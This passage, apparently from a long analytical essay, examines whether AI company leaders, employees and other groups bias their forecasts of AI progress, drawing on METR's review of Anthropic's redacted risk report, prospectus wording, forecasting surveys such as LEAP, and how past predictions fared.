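Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, since details of what sped up Anthropic's research could help rivals speed up theirs, which would worsen the danger METR was assessing. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't tell which purpose mattered more. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the safety policy, gave both reasons and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

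The redactions are weak evidence of underclaiming, though, because Anthropic left METR free to publish its main conclusions. A company that wanted to look slower would have had more reason to hide the estimate than the evidence for it. METR took no payment, but one of its team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and Bot Mutiny notes METR's own warning that criticising redactions could affect its access to companies. Both incentives would tend to make METR gentler, so its criticisms deserve more weight.

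Keeping models private can mislead outsiders even if nobody says anything false. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress hadn't sped up. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

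### The same threshold in a prospectus

Anthropic was also describing this threshold to people who might buy its shares. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the wording in several documents. The table adds the August statements.

| When | Where | What Anthropic said about doubling its pace |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Not yet |
| August | Private version | Just below two; plausibly above it |
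| By early November | Amended prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | The company has met it |

The last two statements, made a day apart, seem to conflict, but Zinner explains that both can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. In the filing, Anthropic based its decision on how fast it was progressing and on the models it expected to build, not on how its current ones had performed. A company that wanted to seem safe now and very powerful later might have written this, but so might an honest company that expected to pass the threshold soon.

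The law gave Anthropic strong reasons to avoid both overstatement and understatement. Investors can sue over important facts missing from a prospectus, and the safe harbour for forecasts does not cover ordinary new listings. Anthropic made its strongest statement about acceleration in its prospectus, where an omission could have exposed it to the most liability. However, METR had published its criticism five days earlier, so the change may have been a response to METR rather than to securities law.

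A company can make bold claims about its technology and only modest ones about the danger in the same document. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic's original prospectus did this. On his reading, the company's central business plan was to have AI improve AI, and it warned that it would otherwise lose to its rivals but mentioned the risk to humanity's survival only briefly. Mowshowitz is very worried about that risk, so he would probably have thought that most prospectuses understated it.

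### Lobbying against AI safety laws

Companies and investors can also pay for campaigns against regulation. To oppose a safety law, they only need to show that a catastrophe is too speculative to justify rules now, not that it is unlikely. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made an argument of this kind in 2023 when he said the fear that AI will kill everyone is unscientific because it has no testable hypothesis.

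In August 2025 his firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. An early target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a law requiring the largest developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophes. Meta set up groups of its own, including the American Technology Excellence Project, and *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

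These campaigns are better evidence of what their backers want than of what they expect from AI. Their messages have mainly been about innovation, competition with China and the difficulty of following different laws in every state. Some advertisements against Bores attacked his former employer's work for the immigration authorities. The industry doesn't all back the same policies either. In 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger AI rules.

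Andreessen's argument has some merit, because it is hard to write a good law against a danger that nobody has observed. But a risk is speculative when the evidence for it is thin, and it may still be large. Investors who find forecasts of catastrophe too speculative to act on have also invested billions of dollars based on forecasts of AI's benefits that are no easier to test.

### Comparing statements by audience

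A company could exaggerate to one audience and understate to another. Suppose its engineers expect AI to be able to do most office work in 2032, but the company tells investors 2029 and regulators 2036. The two public dates average 2032.5, so someone who looked only at the average would find almost no bias. Comparing the dates would reveal a seven-year contradiction without waiting until 2032.

Real contradictions are usually less obvious, because companies tell different audiences about different things. A company may tell investors how much work its model will do and tell regulators that the model's safeguards are good, and both claims can be true. If it told investors that the model would soon replace expert biologists, and told regulators that the model couldn't help anyone make a biological weapon even without safeguards, the claims would be harder to reconcile, because expert biology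 and making such a weapon require many of the same skills.

A fair comparison would use statements about the same event from the same few weeks. Sam Altman suggested to senators in 2023 that the government should license powerful models, but told senators in 2025 that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". The audience was much the same, so the change must have come from something else, such as politics, OpenAI's commercial position or his own opinion. Brockman's support for Leading the Future and his later proposal to limit AI's abilities are also more than a year apart. He may have changed his mind, or he may prefer industry-wide limits to state laws.

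Comparing a company's public statements can show that they are inconsistent, but not which audience heard the truth. Determining that requires the company's private estimates, which METR saw and most people can't. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let legislators compare METR's full findings and the company's internal forecasts with what it has told everyone else.

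## Do people with more at stake forecast faster AI progress?

Few outsiders can see what a company privately expects, but anyone can ask people with different stakes the same question. If people forecast earlier dates because they hope to gain, employees who own shares in an AI company should expect faster progress than people who don't. Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared rail planners with road planners in this way. Both comparisons are difficult to interpret because the groups differ in more than their incentives.

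### What a gap between groups can mean

Suppose employees of AI companies expect AGI in 2035 on average, and professors expect it in 2045. The employees' stock in their companies might explain the ten-year difference, but so might their early access to new models.

People at AI companies also chose to work there, and their forecasts may have influenced that choice. Imagine that computer scientists' honest forecasts for AGI follow a bell curve around 2045, with a standard deviation of ten years. Everyone who expects AGI before 2045 joins an AI company, and everyone else stays at a university. The employees will then expect AGI in 2037 on average, and the academics in 2053. This selection effect produces a 16-year gap without anyone changing their forecast.

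The wording of the question can matter even more. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median date for AI to outperform people at all tasks was 2047. When the question was about automating all human jobs, the median was 2116. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* uses the later date to argue for giving chief executives' timelines little weight. The two events sound nearly identical, but the answers are 69 years apart, so an executive's date for one kind of AGI can't be compared with a professor's date for another.

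Professors may also be biased. If owning shares makes employees' forecasts three years too early and fear of ridicule makes professors' forecasts three years too late, the two biases together account for six years of the gap. Someone who assumes the professors are neutral will attribute all six to the employees' bias. A bias that both groups share would produce no gap.

### Early comparisons

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had helped to collect. Experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI between 15 and 25 years away.

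Armstrong and Sotala also tested the suspicion, known as the Maes–Garreau law, that people predict AI will arrive just in time for them to benefit from it. Someone who hopes AI will cure ageing has a strong personal reason to want it soon. If this hope drove the predictions, the dates should have fallen shortly before each predictor's likely death, and older people should have named earlier dates than younger ones. Armstrong and Sotala found no such pattern.

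AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* later sorted the people in this collection into finer groups. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2031 for futurists, 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, and 2101 for everyone else. These differences may explain why Armstrong and Sotala found so little difference between experts and non-experts, since each of their categories mixed optimists with people who expected AI much later.

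AGI researchers had more to gain from predicting early AGI than people working on other subjects, such as image recognition. But a researcher who thought AGI was a century away would probably have chosen another subject, and AI Impacts suggests this kind of selection as a possible cause of the gap. Futurists were just as optimistic, though few of them were seeking funding for an AGI laboratory. Selection explains this slightly better than a desire for research money does, although futurists may also benefit financially from optimistic forecasts through books and lectures.

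### A panel of 339 experts

The best data now come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the panel's first three surveys. The panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 people who work on AI policy, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

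LEAP avoids several of the problems with older surveys. Everyone answers the same questions, most of which have precise rules for deciding what happened. LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys and offers prizes for accuracy, so panellists have a small reason to forecast honestly.

Murphy and colleagues found that differences between the four groups of experts were "small and rarely statistically significant". If stakes mattered much, the industry group should have stood out. The institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, compares all six pairs of groups on 68 forecasts, and 32 of the 408 comparisons were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 20. The excess is weak evidence of real differences, because the comparisons overlap and someone who is optimistic on one question is often optimistic on the next.

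The institute says this casts doubt on the idea that employees of AI companies are more optimistic about rapid gains. That conclusion is too strong, because only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If those 20 gave forecasts 10 percentage points higher than everyone else's, the average for all 76 would rise by only 2.6 points. Forecasts within the panel vary far more than that. When asked whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%.

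Employees of the leading laboratories were also less likely to take part, making up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving their responses more weight, which barely changed the results. But weighting can't show what the people who declined would have said, and they may have been the busiest or the most discreet.

Among people with a record of accurate forecasting, superforecasters have the least at stake. Their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of cases. They expected less progress than the experts did in 26% of cases and more in 4%. Incentive bias among the experts would produce this pattern, but so would superforecasters knowing less about AI.

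Superforecasters have little at stake, but on some questions they now forecast faster AI progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected.

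### The leaders' public timelines

*Introducing LEAP* collects statements from the heads of the frontier developers, which differ greatly from the panel's forecasts. In January 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be broadly better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman thought AGI would probably arrive during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, put the chance that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, saying in August 2025 that something one could reasonably call AGI was perhaps five to ten years away.

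The four leaders' forecasts differ from the panel's 2050 partly because of definitions. LEAP's AGI has to outperform a top-10% professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human worker. The date also depends on when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. None of the four leaders was answering that question, and an accurate forecast of an easier milestone would be years earlier.

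Forecasts about jobs are somewhat more comparable. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The median LEAP expert expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by 2030. Still, Amodei described something that could happen, while the panel gave the outcome it thought most representative.

### A disputed question

For LEAP's most quoted result, experts estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best match for what had happened. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The average expert's estimate for this scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as the chance of the scenario happening.

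Predicting how a panel will vote is different from estimating the probability of rapid progress. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 25% chance of spectacular progress, in which case 90% of the panel would choose "rapid". Otherwise, only 5% would. On average, she expects about 26% of the panel to choose "rapid", but the most likely share is 5%. She could reasonably give either number as her prediction, and neither is her probability of rapid progress.

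Readers of the institute's post pointed this out within days. Murphy agreed that the results should have said "best matching", since the closest of three scenarios may still describe reality poorly. The institute then rewrote the result as a forecast of the panel's vote. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, argues that many respondents probably misread the question too, because it was long and complicated. If they did, the 23% combines answers to two different questions.

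The mistake matters less for comparing groups, because every group saw the same wording. But asking people to predict a panel's vote could make the groups look more alike than they are. An employee who privately expects rapid progress might lower her answer because she knows that many of the other voters are sceptics. Most of LEAP's questions don't ask people to predict a vote, and the groups gave similar answers to those too.

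### Company employees, economists and the public

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, recruited a separate sample between October 2025 and February 2026. It included 27 employees of AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers. The main results combine these two groups as "AI experts". The survey took eight hours on average. Its "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, is similar to LEAP's.

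| Group | Number | Average weight on the rapid scenario | Median forecast of yearly GDP growth, late 2020s | Same, late 2040s | Same, late 2040s, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts (employees and policy researchers) | 52 | 16% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Economists | 69 | 14% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 13% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 401 | 18% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

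The public, which has the least to gain from an AI company's success, thought rapid progress was more likely than the other groups did. All the groups expected nearly the same economic growth for the rest of this decade. Karger and colleagues found much more disagreement within each group than between groups.

The AI experts do stand out in the last column. They didn't expect much faster AI progress than the economists did, but they thought fast progress would do far more for the economy. Someone selling AI would gain from believing that, but someone who knows AI well and economics less well might also believe it. A LEAP survey from February 2026 gives some support to the second explanation. On the same question, the median among computer scientists, many of them professors, was 5.5%, close to the 6.0% among industry and policy experts and well above the economists' 4.0%.

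Combining the employees with the policy researchers weakens the test because it hides the answers of the employees, whose stakes are the most interesting. The average would be about 16% whether the employees said 20% and the policy researchers 12%, or the reverse. The employees' medians would be worth publishing separately, though a sample of 27 could reveal only a large bias.

### Twenty-five interviews

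A divide did appear when researchers discussed automating AI research at length. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They asked whether AI would do AI research itself, and whether that would set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last.

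Seven of the 25 worked at frontier developers, and most of them saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements. The nine academics more often expected major obstacles, such as getting AI to recognise a truly original idea, and were more sceptical of explosive growth, though one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. Twenty of the 25 counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks.

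Each side thought the other's views were shaped by where they worked. Sceptics pointed out that investors reward companies for big promises, while reviewers reward academics for criticism. A company researcher thought academics couldn't discuss such ideas for fear of losing funding, and an academic agreed that anyone who raised them risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some people at the companies also said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for company jobs, which is the selection effect described earlier.

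Company researchers gave a reason for expecting faster progress that has nothing to do with money. One of them said that people inside the laboratories had watched sceptics' arguments fail every couple of years. This implies that insiders have better evidence, and outsiders can check part of that claim by looking at how models have improved. But staff at a company that encourages talk of an intelligence explosion will also hear arguments that it will happen more often than arguments that it won't.

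The four former employees of frontier developers held mixed views. Their views are useful because they had worked inside a laboratory and no longer drew a salary from one. But four people are too few to show a pattern, and some may have left because they had doubts.

The whole sample was small and not random. Of 182 people invited, 25 agreed to be interviewed. Ten of them came through recommendations or contacts at a training programme for AI safety researchers, and others had published on self-improving AI. Field and colleagues present the interviews as a guide to how people reason and don't claim to measure opinion across the field.

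### Why employees and leaders may differ

The survey and interview results can be reconciled because they cover different subjects. Most survey questions were about subjects such as electricity use, driverless taxis and economic growth, on which working at a laboratory gives little special knowledge. The interviews were about automating AI research, the job these researchers do every day. An average over many subjects could therefore hide a divide on automated AI research. LEAP's fourth survey, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, asked for forecasts on this subject, so comparing its industry and academic panellists would test for the divide in a larger sample.

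The gap between leaders and employees fits the earlier model of exaggeration, in which *g* is what a speaker gains for each year earlier they set the date. An employee's answer to LEAP is pooled into a group median and can't raise the price of her shares, so *g* is close to zero and even a small prize for accuracy can outweigh it. A chief executive's forecast reaches investors, recruits and politicians, so *g* can be much larger. The same person could therefore give an honest date in a survey but an earlier one on stage.

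The survey results are therefore evidence against one kind of incentive bias, in which owning shares leads people to sincerely believe in early dates. That belief should show up in surveys too, and among industry experts as a whole it hardly does. The surveys provide very little evidence about whether leaders exaggerate in public, because they didn't measure what leaders believe.

Leaders may also sincerely hold unusual views. People who found AGI companies tend to be those who expect AGI soonest, while many of their employees joined for interesting work and good pay. Leaders also see more of their companies' plans and results than most of their staff do. Journalists and researchers quote the boldest statements most often, so four famous executives don't represent everyone who runs an AI company.

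Differences among the four leaders offer weak evidence that the need to raise money leads to shorter timelines. Hassabis, who gave the latest dates, runs a laboratory that Google can fund from its profits, while the other three companies depended heavily on outside investors. With only four people, differences in temperament could easily have produced the same pattern by chance.

### Tests that would say more

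A better test would change someone's stake without changing what they know. Researchers could start by following people who change employers. Suppose an academic expects AGI in 2045, joins a frontier developer, and a year later expects it in 2037. Over the same year, the colleagues she left move their forecasts from 2045 to 2042. Her forecast has moved eight years and theirs three, so the new job would account for about five years of her change. Some of those five may come from what she learned there, and some from whatever made her want the job.

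People who leave an AI company are more informative, because they lose their stake at once but keep most of what they know. If they forecast later dates within weeks of leaving and selling their shares, with no bad news about AI in between, incentive bias would be a likely explanation. Employees who sell their shares but stay would provide an even better test, if they sold for an unrelated reason, such as buying a house.

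LEAP could eventually show whether people's forecasts change when they change jobs, because it records where they work and puts some questions to the same people again. In 2026 it compared the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters had given nine months apart about AI's importance by 2040, and both groups had raised their estimates. Nobody appears to have published a comparison for people who changed jobs in between, and there may be very few of them, since the panel has 20 members from the five leading companies.

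Researchers could also test whether employees give earlier dates when they have an audience. They could ask employees when they expect an AI milestone and tell a random half that their names would be published. If the named half gave earlier dates, the difference would show how much the prospect of publication changed their answers. The experiment would not detect bias in forecasts that employees sincerely believe. Field and colleagues kept their interviewees anonymous but had no named group to compare them with.

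Bets make forecasters lose money when they are wrong, and LEAP's accuracy prizes create a milder form of the same incentive. Ordinary bets work badly for the most extreme forecasts, because someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect if they are right. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem by paying Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 in advance. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity still exists in 2030. Such bets show that a forecaster is serious, but $100 is trivial compared with the value of an executive's shares, and an executive could treat a much larger loss as a marketing expense.

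The most direct evidence about the leaders themselves would be internal documents from the same weeks as their public statements. METR's comparison of Anthropic's private and public risk reports came closest, and it found that the public version made the company sound slower. But that comparison concerned how much AI had already sped up research, and nobody has published a similar one for AGI dates. Hiring plans and budgets could help even where no one wrote down a date. If a company told investors that AI would replace most office workers by 2028 while planning to double its own office staff by 2030, the hiring plan would be hard to reconcile with the forecast.

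## How AI forecasts have turned out

If incentives inflate forecasts, people with the most to gain should predict dates that turn out too early, while people with little at stake should err early about as often as late. Surveys can test this only after the predicted dates have passed. That has now happened for several sets of AI forecasts made since 2022, and researchers have scored them.

### The 2022 tournament

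In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting progress in several technologies and dangers to humanity. Participants could win rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They made their last changes to their forecasts by 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

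Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they had given to the results that AI later achieved. On MATH, a benchmark of problems from school mathematics competitions, superforecasters had given the actual result a 9.3% chance and experts 21.4%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across these and two other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

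The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 320,000 tonnes that year, and experts expected 600,000, but the machines captured 10,000.

The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. Experts may generally expect a lot from the technologies they study, because of enthusiasm or self-interest, or because optimists are more likely to enter the field. But AI advanced faster than even they expected. Across all 38 questions that had come due, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple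 rule that extended the current trend.

People who did well on these questions did not share a particular view of the long-term risks, so the results don't help much in deciding whose warnings to believe. The tournament's forecasts about AGI are also still unresolved. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed, while the five AI experts who answered gave 9%.

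### Forecasts for the end of 2025

A more alarmed group made better forecasts about benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people, most of whom it found through X and the site's newsletter. According to Epoch AI, half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

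| Benchmark | Tasks | Median forecast | Best result by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple office tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems with known answers | 40% | 40.7% |

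The survey respondents resemble safety advocates, who have a reason to predict early dates, but they overestimated only one of the five results. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. The survey is a weak test of incentive bias, though, because a survey answer attracts much less attention than a public warning.

Some respondents' Cybench forecasts were too low because of how they reasoned about companies' incentives. They expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might attract scrutiny from regulators, but the companies published them.

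Respondents did worse on questions outside the laboratory. They expected about half the revenue that AI companies earned, and they expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

### Todd's review

Todd (2026) makes the broadest comparison of different groups' forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which covers the 18 months to October 2026. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

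Todd has a stake in how AI forecasts are judged. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on AI risk, and in March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing chief executives' hype, so a finding that AI beat expectations vindicates him. But he scored his own forecasts and reported large misses.

His clearest miss was on FrontierMath. In August 2025, as a member of the LEAP panel, he forecast that the best score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel forecast lower scores. The best model had already passed 32% when 2025 ended, with a score of about 40%. By the following September the top score was 94%, close to what he had expected for 2030. The AI Digest's respondents predicted the 2025 score almost exactly, although they answered more than half a year before he did.

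Another measure is METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Todd used the version that requires AI to succeed 80% of the time. Most forecasters expected this to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that in April. Todd had forecast six hours, which still looked about right in October.

Forecasters came closer on everyday use. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

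LEAP's experts made a similar mistake about programming. In late 2025, their median forecast was that AI would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test based on programming contests, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The result is less dramatic than it sounds, since a commenter pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems, of which the model solved five.

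Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI began improving faster in 2024, and he assumed progress would slow part of the way back to its old rate. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects another two points every six months will forecast 12% after two more years, but if the score keeps doubling, it will reach 64%.

He also offers a rule of thumb that what company leaders said would happen in six months generally took six to 18. By that rule, their forecasts were up to a year too early, while most other people's were too late. Incentives would push leaders to err in this direction, but the error is small.

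The rule is hard to apply to longer forecasts. If leaders are up to a year late no matter how far ahead they forecast, an executive who promises AGI in five years will deliver it in five to six. If everything takes up to three times as long as they say, it could take fifteen. Forecasts about the next few months can't show which pattern is right.

### AI 2027 against events

Safety advocates' most detailed public forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. It describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and includes many numbers that people can check.

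Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared their scenario with events and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the speed they had described. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75% of the scenario's speed, events that take 12 months in the scenario would take 16.

The scenario was slightly too early. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. It was about right on OpenAI's revenue. Its largest errors in 2026 were predicting that the public would become much more concerned about AI and that China's government would merge the country's AI projects into one.

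Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, and some of the improvement since February may come from a change in method. The August update dropped old predictions from the comparison, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, some of which had been too optimistic.

AI 2027 showed what its authors considered the single most likely course of events, but they also thought there was a better than even chance that things would take longer. Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI programmer was 2030. Anyone who heard only the title could easily have overestimated his confidence in 2027.

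The authors have since moved their dates both later and earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### The missed forecast in mathematics

Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years before the median forecast. Herbert Simon erred in the other direction on a similar question in 1957, when he predicted that a computer would soon prove an important theorem. His forecast was about 29 years too early.

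A median forecast of 2054 leaves some chance of an earlier date, so the researchers were badly surprised but had not called the result impossible. If they thought the chance was the same every year, a 50% chance by 2054 implies about a 4% chance by September 2026.

On 6 October OpenAI announced solutions to hundreds more open problems. Tim Santens, a mathematician quoted in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), had considered one of the results, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction". On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of the company's internal models (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). In mid-2025, the big news had been that AI could match the best high-school students.

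Brune and van Erven (2026) write in *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* that proofs now appear at a pace and cost that seemed implausible a few years ago. LEAP's experts had been less surprised than most. In 2025, their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

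Some people with a stake in AI made much better forecasts. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium problems and would need a year or a year and a half. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, which a rival company solved about two months after that period ended.

The LEAP forecasters who thought a solution was likely often cited Hassabis's statement as evidence, while those who thought one unlikely mostly ignored the statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. Hassabis had a motive to exaggerate, but he also knew how the work was going.

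In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also predicted rapid progress in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called the prediction "pure fantasy".

### Dates that company leaders gave

Other forecasts by company leaders have failed. The table gives four of the clearest.

| Who and when | Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
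| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human" | Around the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Mostly missed, except in programming |
| Demis Hassabis, January 2025 | Clinical trials of drugs designed by AI, which he hoped would begin | End of 2025 | Missed; a year later he gave the end of 2026 |
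| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90% of the code" | September 2025 | Missed for the industry as a whole |

Musk introduced his forecast as a guess. Marcus quoted it in full in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* and offered to bet against it, but Musk didn't reply. Musk also said that the total "sentient compute" in AI would probably exceed that of all humans within five years. Marcus asked what "sentient compute" was, and nobody can score that part of the forecast until the term is defined.

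In August 2026 Musk wrote that AI would be able to do anything digital "at a superhuman level by the end of next year". Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, complains that Musk had quietly moved the date from 2025 to 2027. The earlier forecast was for an AI smarter than any human, while the later one covers only digital work. But an AI that smart could presumably do digital work already, so Musk's new date implies that his old one was wrong.

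Altman's forecast was cautious, because he said only that agents "may" do these things. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* explains why most agents didn't. Companies had trained models to reason on problems in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The models became much better at those subjects, but this didn't make them good at booking a flight or organising an event. Agents were more successful at programming. By September 2025 Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months.

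Amodei didn't specify whose code his forecast covered, and most people who heard it would have thought he meant software in general. That autumn, he said AI was already writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, which are among the places where this was most likely to happen.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the tracking website AI Forecast Ledger, makes the leaders look worse than Todd does. By September it had settled five forecasts and counted only one as correct. But AI models check its verdicts, and the site deliberately picks the most attention-grabbing predictions. It also can't settle most of the cautious forecasts yet, because they have later dates.

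Outspoken sceptics have a poor record too. In November 2024 the technology critic Ed Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology companies no longer knew how to grow. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked the companies' accounts and found that Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by another 30% in the first half of 2026, and that Google's parent company grew as well. Luu has no particular stake in AI companies, and in 2022 he found that futurists' predictions were mostly wrong.

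### Medicine, and the gap between ability and use

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who then worked at Google, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage.

Hinton was wrong about the date, but the number of radiologists is a poor test of his prediction about AI's ability. A hospital could have software that reads scans better than its radiologists and still need them to examine patients, perform procedures and take legal responsibility. It might need more radiologists than before if cheaper scans led doctors to order more.

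It is too early to judge more recent promises. Hassabis said in April 2025 that AI might help to end disease within about a decade. The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* reports on scientists who doubt such claims. They have good reason to, since even a drug that AI designs in a day normally needs years of trials in people. Mathematical proofs don't need such trials, so AI's success in mathematics is weak evidence of how soon cures will arrive.

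Outside medicine, too, people have been slower to use AI than its test scores might suggest. At the end of 2025 the best model scored higher than human experts on RE-Bench's research problems, but AI assisted with only 5.7% of work tasks. Lifland and Kokotajlo also note that companies selling AI agents as personal assistants struggled to get them widely used that year.

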